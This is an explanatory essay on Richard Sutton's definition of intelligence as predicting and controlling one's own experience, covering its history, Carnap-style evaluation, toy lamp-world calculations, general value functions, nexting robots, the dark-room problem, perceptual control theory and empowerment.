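# Intelligence as the ability to predict and control one's own experience: the definition and the objections to it

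## The definition and where it comes from

According to the experiential definition of intelligence, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can predict and control its own experience. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how systems learn by trial and error from rewards. It owes most to Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and co-author of the field's standard textbook. The definition refers only to the signals that pass between an agent and whatever lies outside it, and not to problems, tests, language or other people. This simplicity is its main attraction, but many of the objections to it are that it leaves out something important.

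### The vocabulary

An agent is anything that receives signals from a world and sends actions back to it. Squirrels, robots, thermostats and programs that route packets through the internet are all agents. An agent's environment is whatever it exchanges these signals and actions with. The exchange happens in small, equal time steps. Sutton, in *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, suggests thinking of a step as roughly a tenth of a second.

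*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sorts the signals into three kinds. The action is what the agent sends out. The observation is the larger of the two incoming signals, such as a camera image or a temperature reading. It may not show the whole environment, just as a photograph of a cup leaves out the far side. The reward is a single number that also arrives at every step, and the agent's goal is to maximize the total reward over time. The agent's experience is the step-by-step record of all three signals, and the agent has access to nothing else.

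A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation, such as "Switch the heating on below 19 degrees". Some policies are partly random and give only a probability for each action. The agent cannot inspect the environment directly, so it has to judge its situation from past signals. Sutton says it should keep a running summary of its past, which he calls its state. He considers a summary good if it is "useful for predicting and controlling future experience", so he judges what is worth remembering by the same two abilities that define intelligence.

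"Experience" here means recorded signals. Sutton (2012) describes it in *Experience-Oriented Artificial Intelligence* as the explicit sequence of actions and sensations over an agent's life, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast he calls it "the things that actually happen in your life". A robot's log file, with one row per time step and a column for each sensor and motor, would contain all of the robot's experience. A thermostat's experience consists of temperatures and switch positions. The definition takes no position on whether the robot or the thermostat feels anything. Sutton's own examples sometimes involve feeling, such as a person who insists on having felt warm in a room, but his arguments require only that the data belong to one agent.

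An agent's actions are part of its experience, and it controls them trivially. If that counted, any machine with a motor would score well. The definition therefore concerns control over the observations and reward the agent receives, and Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski accordingly write of controlling "sensory input signals".

### From the essays to Oak Lab

The idea began with an objection in Sutton's *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (2001) and the short essays that followed it that November: AI systems relied on people to keep their knowledge correct. A database may contain the sentence "birds have wings", but it cannot check whether the sentence is true. A robot with a visual chair detector has nearly the same problem, because a person still has to point out the detector's mistakes. If the robot also has routines for trying to sit down, it can test the detector itself. Sutton generalized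 this into the principle that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge without help.

Predictions fit the principle well because an agent can check them by waiting. Sutton (2000) had already suggested, at the start of *Mind Is About Conditional Predictions*, that the purpose of much mental activity is to make predictions. Reinforcement learning already had two kinds of prediction: the next state and reward if the agent takes a certain action now, and the total future reward if it follows a certain policy from now on. Sutton generalised these by making a prediction depend on the state in which the agent makes it, the policy the agent then follows, and an outcome that marks when to check the prediction.

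Sutton's example is someone who knows that if they walk to the corner at noon, a bus will come within the hour to take them home. Writing this as a one-in-six chance for each ten-minute slot loses the most useful part, which is that if no bus has come by 12:55, one is certain to come in the next five minutes. Tying the prediction to the outcome keeps this information, because it then says that when the bus arrives, the time will be one o'clock or earlier. An agent can test this by walking to the corner, waiting for the bus and looking at the clock, without anyone interpreting anything on its behalf. Sutton proposed that much, if not most, of our knowledge takes this form.

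Sutton drew the boundary between the agent and everything else in his 2001 essays. In *Subjective Knowledge*, dated 6 April, he argued that knowledge must come down to sensation and action, and that the physical world is a hypothesis that explains them. *Mind Is About Information*, dated 19 November, contains the "buttons and lights" model, which has lasted. In this model, a mind has an interface of buttons, which are its output bits, and lights, which are its input bits, and it can never reach the other side. The mind invents the idea of a physical world to explain the pattern of the lights and how they respond to the buttons. Sutton called the model a cartoon and valued its clarity.

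In the same essay, Sutton discusses purpose, using the psychologist William James's contrast between an air bubble and a frog that each rise through water into an upturned jar. The bubble stays there, while the frog keeps trying things until it finds a way around. Sutton agrees with James that the mark of a mind is varying the means while keeping the end fixed. By the end of 2001, Sutton had written about all the parts of the definition, namely prediction, an interface, and action toward an end, but he had not yet combined them into a statement about intelligence.

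Over the next two decades, Sutton extended the programme to more of AI. In the 2012 talk, he proposed that knowledge, planning and the representation of states should all be "in terms of experience". For example, the state "John is in the coffee room" becomes the prediction that the agent will see John if it goes there. He added that one could read each "should" as a "could", or even a "perhaps could".

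By the time of his talk on sensorimotor experience he was telling the history of the whole field this way. (Amii's *AI Seminar* (2022), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, puts a seminar of his on the subject in February of that year.) Sutton divides the history into four steps:

- Agenthood, or having experience at all. Most AI programs before about 1985 took a start state and a goal state and searched for operations leading from one to the other. They had no sensors, and never carried out the solution.
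- Reward, which states goals in terms of experience. The older habit was to describe a goal as a condition of the world, such as a finished tower of blocks.
- Experiential state. A classical program would store "block C is on block A" and assume a match with the world. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, instead used the last four frames of video as its state.
- Predictive knowledge, on which to know something is to predict experience.

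He says the last two steps are far from complete. "The seventh pixel will be blue in three steps" is plainly a prediction of experience, but "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" does not look like one. He begins the talk by asking whether an explanation of intelligence will ultimately use experiential terms (sensations, actions, rewards, time steps) or objective ones (objects, people, places, atoms), and ends by suggesting that the explanation may turn out to be experiential. This is a conjecture about future science, and one can accept it without accepting any particular definition of intelligence.

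The Alberta Plan, from the same year, sets out a research programme based on that bet. Sutton and colleagues want to understand and build long-lived agents that "come to predict and control their sensory input signals", especially reward, in a world far more complex than the agents themselves. This aim requires an agent to act in order to control its inputs, keep learning to cope with change, and plan with a learned model of the world so that it can adapt quickly. They rule out reliance on special training sets or training periods, so the agent does the same kinds of learning and planning at every time step.

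The plan has twelve steps, and the early ones alternate between prediction and control. Step 3 covers learning general value functions, which predict the future total of any chosen signal, not only reward. Step 4 covers control, step 5 prediction, and step 6 control again. The later steps add planning and combine the parts into prototypes. The basic agent has four components, which divide in a similar way. Value functions and a transition model, which predicts the next state and reward, are used for prediction, and policies are used for control. Perception maintains the summary of the past that the other three use.

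Step 11 is called Oak, short for "Options and Knowledge", according to the blogger galtay's summary of Sutton's 2025 keynote on the subject. An option is a policy together with a condition for stopping, and the knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following options until they stop. The bus prediction of 2000 is the same idea in less technical terms.

Oak is now also a company. In July 2026, Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding modern reinforcement learning, announced that he and Khurram Javed, a former student, were leaving John Carmack's Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that the company aims to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the power of a human brain. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the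 two founders rely heavily on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent's predictions will therefore always be approximations, and it must keep revising them. If they are right, no agent ever predicts and controls its experience completely, so intelligence under this definition can only be a matter of degree.

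### A research aim and Sutton's own definition

Strictly, Sutton defines intelligence in terms of achieving goals, not as the prediction and control of experience. The Alberta Plan presents prediction and control of inputs as what agents should come to do, which is a goal for researchers. Sutton's definition comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Sutton adopted that wording in an essay of July 2016. In the abstract of a talk at Stanford, Sutton (2023) again described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and contrasted it with the ability to mimic people.

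Sutton comes closest to the experiential version in the research summary on the University of Alberta's *Rich Sutton, PhD* page, where he writes of trying to understand "what it means to be intelligent, to predict and influence the world", and then goes on to learning, perceiving, acting and thinking. Amii's *Learning from experience*, a profile of Sutton, repeats the phrase almost word for word. The phrase is suggestive but weak evidence, because predicting and influencing the world may be his explanation of being intelligent or just the next item on a list. It also refers to the world rather than to experience. That difference matters a little less because the same summary describes the interaction between agent and environment as, in some sense, "the only thing that is real". On that view, predicting the world is not much different from predicting what the agent receives from it.

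The experiential definition is a reconstruction. Its content comes from the Alberta Plan, and the research summary suggests that this content is what being intelligent amounts to. The 2016 essay supports the words "to the extent that", because in it Sutton welcomes the fact that a person, a thermostat, a chess program and a corporation all achieve goals to various degrees. An objection that defeats the reconstruction may not defeat Sutton's own position. Other people have independently come close to the experiential definition. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence outright by improved prediction, control and robustness, though across a range of environments and not over the agent's own stream of signals.

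The reconstructed version is still worth taking seriously, because Sutton believes that goals are well described as maximising reward, and reward is one of the signals in experience. If that is right, achieving goals is a way of controlling experience, and the two definitions may be more similar than they seem.

### How to judge a definition of this kind

Nobody can look up whether the definition is true. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty with "probability". His solution was what he called explication, which means replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one that science can use. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies this method to intelligence and quotes Carnap's warning that asking whether such a replacement is right or wrong "makes no good sense". We can instead ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory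 than its competitors, and Carnap gave four criteria for judging this.

The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the same cases. Chen's example of a failure is defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact but unrelated to intelligence. The match need not be perfect. People once counted whales and seals as fish, and zoologists gave up that usage because a narrower concept was more useful to them. So the experiential definition could still be acceptable if it made a thermostat slightly intelligent, but it would be very hard to defend if it made a thermostat more intelligent than a mathematician.

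The definition is initially weakest on exactness. It does not specify how far ahead an agent must predict, how to score a near miss, or whether control means bringing about something in particular or merely making a difference. The phrase "to the extent that" also makes intelligence a matter of degree. Carnap distinguished concepts that classify things from concepts that rank them and concepts that measure them, and a definition by degree must provide at least a ranking. But if one agent predicts better and another controls better, the definition as it stands does not settle which is more intelligent.

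A fruitful concept is one that figures in many general laws. The wording of a definition doesn't show whether its concept is fruitful, and Chen concedes that only later science can settle the question. For the experiential definition, the obvious place to look for such laws is the relation between prediction and control. A theorem that no agent can control its inputs well without predicting them would strongly support the definition, because it would explain why the two belong in one concept.

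Carnap's last criterion is simplicity, and he wanted only as much of it as the other three allow. With two verbs, "predict" and "control", and one object, "one's own experience", the definition is about as simple as a definition of intelligence can be. Each attempt to make the verbs exact risks making it less simple.

### Four lamp worlds

A small version of the buttons-and-lights picture allows exact calculations that each fit on a line. An agent has two buttons and one light. At each time step it sees whether the light is on, presses one button, and then sees the light again. It receives a reward of 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. There are four versions of this setup, which differ only in the wiring behind the buttons and light.

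| World | What the light does next | Light after presses 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, starting from off | Best average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Button 1 turns it on, button 2 turns it off | on, on, off, on, off, off | 1 |
| B | It alternates, whatever the agent presses | on, off, on, off, on, off | 1/2 |
| C | It follows a fair coin, whatever the agent presses | off, on, on, off, off, on (one possible run) | 1/2 |
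| D | Button 1 toggles it, button 2 leaves it alone | on, off, off, on, on, on | 1 |

In D the light begins on or off with equal probability; the table simply shows a run in which it began off.

In A the best policy is to always press button 1. In D it is to press button 1 when the light is off and button 2 when it is on, which earns a reward at every step. In B and C every policy earns the same long-run average reward of one half. But the light in B is perfectly predictable once the agent has seen it, while in C watching the light doesn't help the agent predict it. An agent that ignored its inputs could still keep the light on in A, but not in D, because it couldn't tell whether a toggle would help or hurt.

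The worlds also show why experience has to include the agent's actions. If the agent presses buttons at random, the record of the light alone looks like a series of coin flips in A, C and D, and no statistical test on that record could distinguish the three. Including the button presses in the record makes it possible to distinguish them. In A the light matches the last button pressed, in D the last button determines whether the light changed, and in C the presses give no information about the light.

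Even the full record can fail to show a difference if the policy is too narrow. An agent in D that only presses button 1 sees the light alternate between on and off, exactly as it would in B. It could predict its experience perfectly for a million steps and never find out that it could have kept the light on. Pressing button 2 once would have revealed the difference, because in B the light would still have changed, while in D it would have stayed as it was.

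## Predicting experience

Scoring a prediction requires knowing which signal the agent is predicting, how the agent will behave in the meantime, and when to compare the prediction with what happened. Making "predict" exact is mostly a matter of specifying these details.

### From the next step to the next bus

The simplest predictions are about the next time step, such as a language model's prediction of the next piece of text. In lamp world D, an agent can learn that if the light is off and it presses button 1, the light will come on. Four such rules, one for each combination of light and button, describe all of D, and the agent can look further ahead by chaining them. Chaining takes more computation in a larger world. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a robot that knows it will bump into something within a few seconds if it keeps moving. With steps of a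 tenth of a second, the robot would have to chain dozens of predictions to work that out.

A longer-range prediction has to specify a way of behaving. Sutton points out that knowing how long it takes to drive to work is knowing what would happen if one drove there. Likewise, when the light in D is on, it will be on in five steps if the agent keeps pressing button 2, and off if it keeps pressing button 1. There is no fact about the light's future state for the agent to predict until someone specifies the presses.

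Many useful predictions also have no fixed date. We might predict what dice will show when they stop tumbling, or the price of a share when we sell it. Sutton calls this conditioning on outcomes, since the time to check depends on an event. Another example is his bus, which is certain to come by one o'clock, a prediction the agent can check at one o'clock as well as when the bus arrives. An agent that knew only that the bus had a one-in-six chance of coming in each ten-minute slot, and treated the slots as independent, would put the chance of no bus by one o'clock at (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, when it is zero.

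### General value functions

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues combined these ideas in the general value function. In its simplest form it is:

v(s) = E[ r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + … | the state at time t is s, and the agent follows π ]

- v(s) is the correct prediction for an agent in state s.
- r is the signal to predict, such as a bump sensor or a battery voltage. The letter stands for "reward" because ordinary value functions predict only reward.
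- t is the present time step, so r(t+1) is the signal one step from now.
- γ (gamma) is the discount, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which gives later signals less weight.
- π (pi) is the policy the agent follows from now on.
- E is the expected value, an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a bump sensor reads 1 on the third step from now and 0 at all other times, and the discount is 0.9. The value is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If the robot has an even chance of hitting the wall, the value is half that, 0.405.

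The discount γ sets how far ahead the prediction reaches, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about ten steps for a discount of 0.9. With that discount, suppose the signal is the light and the agent starts in world D with the light on. Always pressing button 2 has a value of 10, because the light stays on. Always pressing button 1 has a value of about 4.74, because the light is on only every second step. In world C, the value is 5 whatever the agent presses.

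A constant discount doesn't suit the bus prediction, because the bus is no less certain to come for being 50 minutes away. So the full version lets the discount vary with the state and adds a final amount, z, when the prediction ends. Sutton and colleagues interpret a discount of 0.9 as a 10% chance that the prediction ends at each step. For the bus, we can set r to 0 throughout, and γ to 1 until the bus comes and 0 when it does. The final amount z is 1 if the clock then shows one o'clock or earlier, and 0 otherwise. The value is the probability that the bus comes in time, which in Sutton's example is 1. The world can carry on after a prediction ends: in a race, one prediction might end at the halfway mark and another, for the racer's spouse, when the racer gets home for dinner.

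On this account, a prediction is more accurate the closer it is to the value in the formula. One can rarely judge this from a single trial. The robot with an even chance of hitting the wall should predict 0.405, but the outcome will be worth either 0.81 or 0, so even a perfect prediction will differ from the outcome every time. Researchers therefore average the squared error over many trials.

### Learning by temporal differences

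An agent could learn such predictions by waiting to observe everything they cover, but this is slow when the events are distant. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988, lets it start learning after one step. The agent multiplies its new prediction by the discount and adds the signal that has just arrived. This sum estimates the same quantity as the prediction it made a step earlier, but uses one more step of experience. The agent then moves the earlier prediction part of the way towards the sum.

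A hypothetical robot repeatedly rolls down the same corridor and bumps into the wall at the end. All its predictions start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and each update moves a prediction halfway towards its target. On the first run, only the prediction from one step before the wall changes, rising to 0.5. On the second run, this prediction rises to 0.75 and the one from two steps before the wall to 0.225, which is half of 0.9 × 0.5. The prediction from three steps before the wall first changes on the third run, rising to about 0.10. After many runs, the three predictions settle at 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

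With each run, the robot therefore learns to predict the bump one step earlier. In a common refinement, it keeps a fading record of recent situations, so that it can correct several earlier predictions at once after a single surprise. A real robot never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it describes each situation by a list of features, such as "front distance sensor reads low", and adjusts the weight it gives to each feature.

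### Nexting on a robot

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert uses the word "nexting" for the small predictions people constantly make about what will happen to them next, such as what the next note of a tune will be. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, tested whether a robot could learn to do this on a large scale. Their robot, the Critterbot, had 53 sensor readings, including light, acceleration and motor temperature. It followed the wall of a two-metre square pen with a lamp on one side, completing a lap about every 40 seconds. It steered by a fixed rule, except for one action in twenty, which it chose at random.

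The robot learned 2,160 predictions at once, of which 212 were about its sensors and 1,948 were about 487 features. It predicted each sensor and feature at four time scales of about 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. An ordinary laptop updated all the predictions in 55 milliseconds, within the robot's 100-millisecond time step.

To judge accuracy, the researchers used the full log of the run to compute the best weights possible in hindsight. By the end of the 3-hour-20-minute run, the robot's eight-second prediction of a light sensor was nearly as accurate as the prediction those weights would have given. Accuracy improved most in the first half hour. Averaged over 100 laps, the prediction rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before the sensor reading did. The robot once stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors, and its predictions became poor for a while before recovering.

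The hindsight standard is not very demanding, because it is only the best result possible with the robot's particular features, and even the predictions that meet it contained errors. The fixed rule steered the robot, so the predictions had no effect on its behavior. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn to make many predictions about its experience, but it did not test whether doing so makes the agent more capable.

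A year later, in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, the same three researchers had the robot learn to predict the results of behaviour it was not engaged in at the time (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012). While moving at random, the robot learned to predict each sensor's readings under five policies: only driving forward, only reversing, only turning one way, only turning the other way, and standing still. With 53 sensors and three time scales, this made 795 predictions. To check them, the researchers interrupted the robot about every five seconds and made it follow one of the policies for five seconds. They divided the average squared error by the variance of the outcomes, which gives the share of the variation that the predictions fail to explain. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The average score over all the predictions ended below 1.

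These tests took up half of the robot's 7.3 hours, and testing a thousand policies this way would have taken far too long. White and colleagues therefore switched to a measure that the robot could compute while running, and used it to track the learning of a thousand predictions about a thousand different policies. The measure compares each prediction with the next signal plus the next prediction, but only as far as the robot's features can express the difference, so it can fall to zero even if the features are too crude for good predictions. This limits Sutton's principle that an AI system should verify its own knowledge. An agent can test a few of its "what if" predictions by acting on them, but for most it can check only that they are consistent with one another.

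*Monitoring and Prediction in Smart Energy Systems via Multi-timescale Nexting* (2016) later applied nexting to sensor data from energy systems. The Critterbot needed a separate predictor for each time scale. *Gamma-Nets* (2019) replaced these with a single neural network that takes the time scale as an input. The paper tested the network on a square wave, signals from a robot arm, and reward in Atari games.

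### Predictive information

Prediction error measures how well an agent predicts, but not how much there was to predict. Bialek and Tishby (1999), in *Predictive Information*, measure the second quantity in bits. Predictive information is the average of

log₂ [ P(past and future) / ( P(past) × P(future) ) ]

where P is the probability of a particular sequence of signals. If the past has no bearing on the future, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the result is 0 bits.

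In lamp world B the light alternates, so there are only two possible histories, which we should consider equally likely before looking. Each past goes with exactly one future, so each matching pair has probability 1/2, as does each past alone and each future alone. The fraction is (1/2) / (1/4) = 2, and its logarithm is 1 bit. Watching for longer doesn't increase this, because a single observation of the light determines all the later ones.

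In C the light follows a fair coin, so the predictive information is 0 bits. It is also 0 in A and D if the agent presses its buttons at random, since the light alone then looks like coin flips. The table adds what the agent can learn about the next light from its own presses.

| World (random presses) | Light's past about its future | Next press alone about the next light | Present light and next press together |
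|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| C | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| D | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In D, the current light and the press together determine the next light, but neither helps to predict it alone. An agent that studied its sensations and its actions separately would therefore conclude that D was pure noise.

The figures also depend on the agent's policy. If the agent in A always presses button 1, the light stays on, and its predictive information is 0 bits because a constant signal carries no information. That agent earns the highest possible reward and never makes a wrong prediction. Since good control can reduce predictive information to zero, the measure by itself is a poor score for intelligence.

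Predictive information is more useful as a description of worlds. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby distinguish signals by how their predictive information changes with observation time. It can stay finite, as in B. It can grow with the logarithm of the time, as with a coin of unknown bias, where each toss reveals less about the bias than the one before. It can also grow faster, as a power of the time, which they associate with patterns that no finite list of parameters can describe. In a world where predictive information keeps growing, an agent always has more to learn.

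But the 1 bit in B is there whether or not any agent notices it. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011), Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues instead measured the agent, using the information that its sensors at one step share with its motors at the next. This quantity rose as their simulated agents evolved over thousands of generations to solve a navigation task. It is less suitable for agents that rely on memory, because it ignores what they saw earlier. It also goes beyond prediction, because it measures what the agent acts on.

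### The dark room

Suppose intelligence were only prediction, scored by accuracy, and the agent in C could enter a room where the light is always off. It would be wrong half the time if it stayed with the coin, and never wrong in the dark room. To maximize its score, it should enter the room and stay there, even though its average reward would fall from one half to zero.

This is the dark-room problem, which critics first raised against theories of the brain. Predictive processing is the view that the brain's central task is to minimise errors in its predictions of sensory input. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends this idea to all living things, which he argues act to avoid surprise. "Surprise" here means how improbable a sensation is according to some model. But animals play and explore rather than seek out dark corners.

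*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a conversation about the problem between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise exists only relative to a model, which includes everything that a creature's body, brain and evolutionary past lead it to expect. A dark room has a low H(s), the variability of the sensations on their own, but creatures minimise H(s | m), the average surprise of those sensations given the model m. An animal that expects light, food and company will find a dark room very surprising and leave, while a cave animal will stay because its model fits caves.

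Chris Thornton, the information theorist, objects that this reply can accommodate any behaviour. He imagines four robot cameras at a football match that all minimise surprise and receive an image with a pink blob in one corner. The first expects solid objects, so it moves about to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. The third expects texture, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, realises a pink elephant is on the pitch, and flees. Friston answers that in any given environment one model will have the lowest average surprise, and that selection will favour it. The philosopher Andy Clark is only partly persuaded, because many species live in the same wood and each survives in its own way.

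*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) supports Thornton's point by comparing explanations based on prediction with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Skinner had to say that people who talk to themselves are reinforcing themselves, and Noam Chomsky replied that such an explanation was either false or empty. Sun and Firestone think the same of the claim that we leave dark rooms because we predict that we will leave. They also reject the answer that hunger would drive us out because, as the philosopher Colin Klein observed, someone lying in the dark can predict that their hunger will get worse until they die.

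The objection drew two main replies. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that some predictions are optimistic and resist revision. The body goes on expecting adequate blood sugar even in a famine, so the error persists until the animal eats. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by adding a drip and a thermostat to the dark room, and doubt that anyone would stay even then. More seriously, they object that an optimistic prediction is a prediction of what one wants, so this reply implicitly brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. They also describe someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight and asks their friends to stop them. If predictions worked by making themselves come true, this one should lead to more drinking.

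In the other reply, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent minimising error over the long run has to be curious now. Leaving the room raises its error for a while, but what it learns outside helps it predict better later. Sun and Firestone answer that people also replay songs they know by heart, and that terminally ill patients take trips they have always dreamed of, even though they have little future left to predict.

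Curiosity is the better reply for a definition of intelligence, because it doesn't depend on the expectations an agent starts with. Friston's reply makes the problem worse. If we score each agent by its surprise relative to its own model, a cave animal that expects darkness and gets it will score as well as a scientist. That may be acceptable in a theory of why animals stay where they are, but it would be an odd way to rank agents by intelligence.

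Changing the score only changes which room a robot could stay in to score well. White and colleagues gave predictions of a constant signal a score of 1, so a robot in a dark, silent room would get no credit. Predictive information in that room is also zero. But both measures would favour a room with a regularly blinking light, as in B, although staying there is hardly more intelligent than staying in the dark.

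A better answer is that intelligence is an ability, so a mathematician who sits in the dark doesn't become more intelligent by having nothing to get wrong. If we test an agent's predictions across many situations, including ones it would never choose, it gains nothing by hiding. Even so, predicting well isn't enough for intelligence. Two agents in world A could both know exactly how the buttons work, while one always presses button 1 and lives in the light and the other always presses button 2 and lives in the dark. They would score the same on every test of prediction, though one earns the maximum reward and the other earns none.

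### The case for accurate prediction

Tjøstheim and Stephens still think that accurate prediction is a good approximation to intelligence. By accuracy they mean getting both the category and the details right. A predator that expects prey at a watering hole is correct if any prey turns up, and more precise if it also predicted that an antelope would come in the morning.

Their first argument is about speed. An animal needs time to sense, decide and move, so reacting is not enough when its surroundings change faster than that. An anti-aircraft gunner has to aim at where the plane will be when the shell arrives, and a lion has to anticipate its prey's turns or it will tire before catching anything. Natural selection will therefore favour better predictors in such surroundings.

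They also argue that as obstacles become more complex, fewer responses work, so an animal has to predict more accurately. An animal can get past a fallen tree in several ways, so a rough prediction will do. A rival crow that moves its food to prevent theft is much harder to deal with, because it makes predictions too. Prediction also saves energy, since trying something out in the mind usually takes less energy than trying it with the body.

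Tjøstheim and Stephens treat general intelligence separately, as the ability to carry predictions from one setting to another by stripping away the context. The predictions lose some precision, but a rough prediction in a new place is still better than a guess. They illustrate the difference with *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. It plucks their webs, adjusting the rhythm to each victim, and can plan a detour to prey it can no longer see. They consider it highly intelligent for a spider but not very general, since it seems to learn little and lives in a fairly uniform habitat. City finches have more general intelligence, and are better than country finches at solving problems and unlearning old rules.

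This account largely avoids the dark room problem, because survival determines which predictions matter, and an animal that predicted only darkness would starve. But survival depends on what the animal does. A lion that foresaw an antelope's every turn but couldn't change its own course would go hungry. Tjøstheim and Stephens themselves write that choosing the best behaviour is what counts and that predictions help with the choice. They also accept that an organism may foresee events but lack the skill to influence them. Chen's extended predictive hypothesis addresses this by adding the ability to benefit from one's predictions, and the experiential definition does so by adding control.

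## Controlling experience, and whether control requires prediction

Control can mean holding an input at a chosen value, as a thermostat does. It can mean being able to change one's inputs, whether or not the change is useful. It can also mean raising one's total reward. An agent can do well by one standard and badly by another, so we must separate them before asking whether control requires prediction.

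### Holding an input steady

According to William Powers's perceptual control theory, organisms act to keep their perceptions at preferred values, and vary their movements as much as this takes. *The Take Control Course* gives the example of a socially anxious person who likes to stay far from other people. During a conversation, they keep stepping forwards and backwards so that the distance stays roughly the same.

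Powers (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, describes a feedback loop with two independent variables. The reference signal r is the value the perception should have, and the disturbance D is whatever else affects the input. *Perceptual Control Theory* gives four equations for the loop, in which each K is a constant:

- p = Ki·Qi. The perception p is proportional to the input quantity Qi.
- e = r − p. The error e is the gap between the reference and the perception.
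- Qo = Ko·e. The output Qo is proportional to the error.
- Qi = Kf·Qo + Kd·D. The output and the disturbance together determine the input.

Combining them gives p = (G·r + Ki·Kd·D) / (1 + G), where G is Ki × Ko × Kf, the strength of the whole loop. Suppose G is 99, Ki and Kd are both 1, the reference r is a room temperature of 20 degrees and the disturbance D is the outdoor temperature. The room settles at 19.9 degrees when it is 10 degrees outside, and at 19.7 when it is 10 below zero. A 20-degree drop outdoors therefore lowers the room temperature by only a fifth of a degree, although nothing in the equations forecasts or measures the weather. *PCT and Beyond* (2016) contrasts this reliance on feedback with mainstream control engineering, which concentrates on modelling the controlled system.

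The theory suits the experiential definition because it is about inputs. As *Allostatic Self-efficacy* points out, an organism can infer the state of its surroundings only through perception, so controlling something means keeping the matching sensory inputs at the desired level. But a thermostat is nearly perfect by this standard. It holds one perception at a value someone else chose, and we can infer little about intelligence from how precisely it does this.

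### Making a difference

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that needs no reference value. They called it empowerment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give the original formula, which in plainer notation is:

empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(a₁, …, aₙ ; oₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the agent's next n actions, and oₙ is the observation that follows the last of them. I is mutual information, the average number of bits that the actions give about the observation. Predictive information is the same quantity, measured between the past and the future instead of between actions and a later observation. The "max" means the largest value of I across all probability distributions p over action sequences.

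If an agent's actions do nothing, its empowerment is 0 bits. If it can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable observations, its empowerment is log₂ N bits (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026), so eight outcomes give 3 bits. Only outcomes that the agent can observe count. Salge, Glackin and Polani therefore describe empowerment, in *Empowerment* (2013), as a measure of both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control. Someone who flicks a switch for a lamp in a distant room influences the lamp, but has no empowerment if they never see the result.

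In lamp world A, button 1 turns the light on and button 2 turns it off. An agent that presses each button half the time completely determines the next state of the light, so one-step empowerment is 1 bit. Planning more presses ahead doesn't increase it, because the final observation is still either on or off. In B the light alternates whichever button the agent presses, and in C a coin flip sets it, so empowerment is 0 bits in both.

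In World D, button 1 toggles the light and button 2 leaves it alone. If we don't know whether the light is on, a press gives no information about the light's next state, so empowerment is 0 bits. Once we know, each button has a definite result and empowerment is 1 bit. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) calls these two versions context-free and context-dependent empowerment, and notes that an agent needs the context-dependent version to choose its actions using empowerment.

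Philippe Capdepuy later changed the formula to allow for agents that react to what they see along the way. This version adds up the influence on every observation, taking earlier observations into account. Over ten steps in A it gives 10 bits. In D it gives 9 if the first light is unknown, because only the first press has an unpredictable result.

### Reward, and how the scores come apart

Reward adds a preference between outcomes. In D, an agent that reads the light can earn a reward at every step. An agent that ignores its inputs averages 1/2 per step, whatever sequence of presses it follows, because for every run in which the light is on at a given step, there is an equally likely run with the same presses and the opposite starting light in which it is off at that step.

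| World | One-step empowerment, present light unknown | One-step empowerment, present light known | Best average reward, ignoring the light | Best average reward, reading the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| D | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 |

An agent in B can predict its experience perfectly without controlling any of it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) describes a more realistic case, a system that has learned the sequence of a traffic light. It can accurately predict the next color, but it has no other way to respond if the light breaks or someone needs to stop the traffic.

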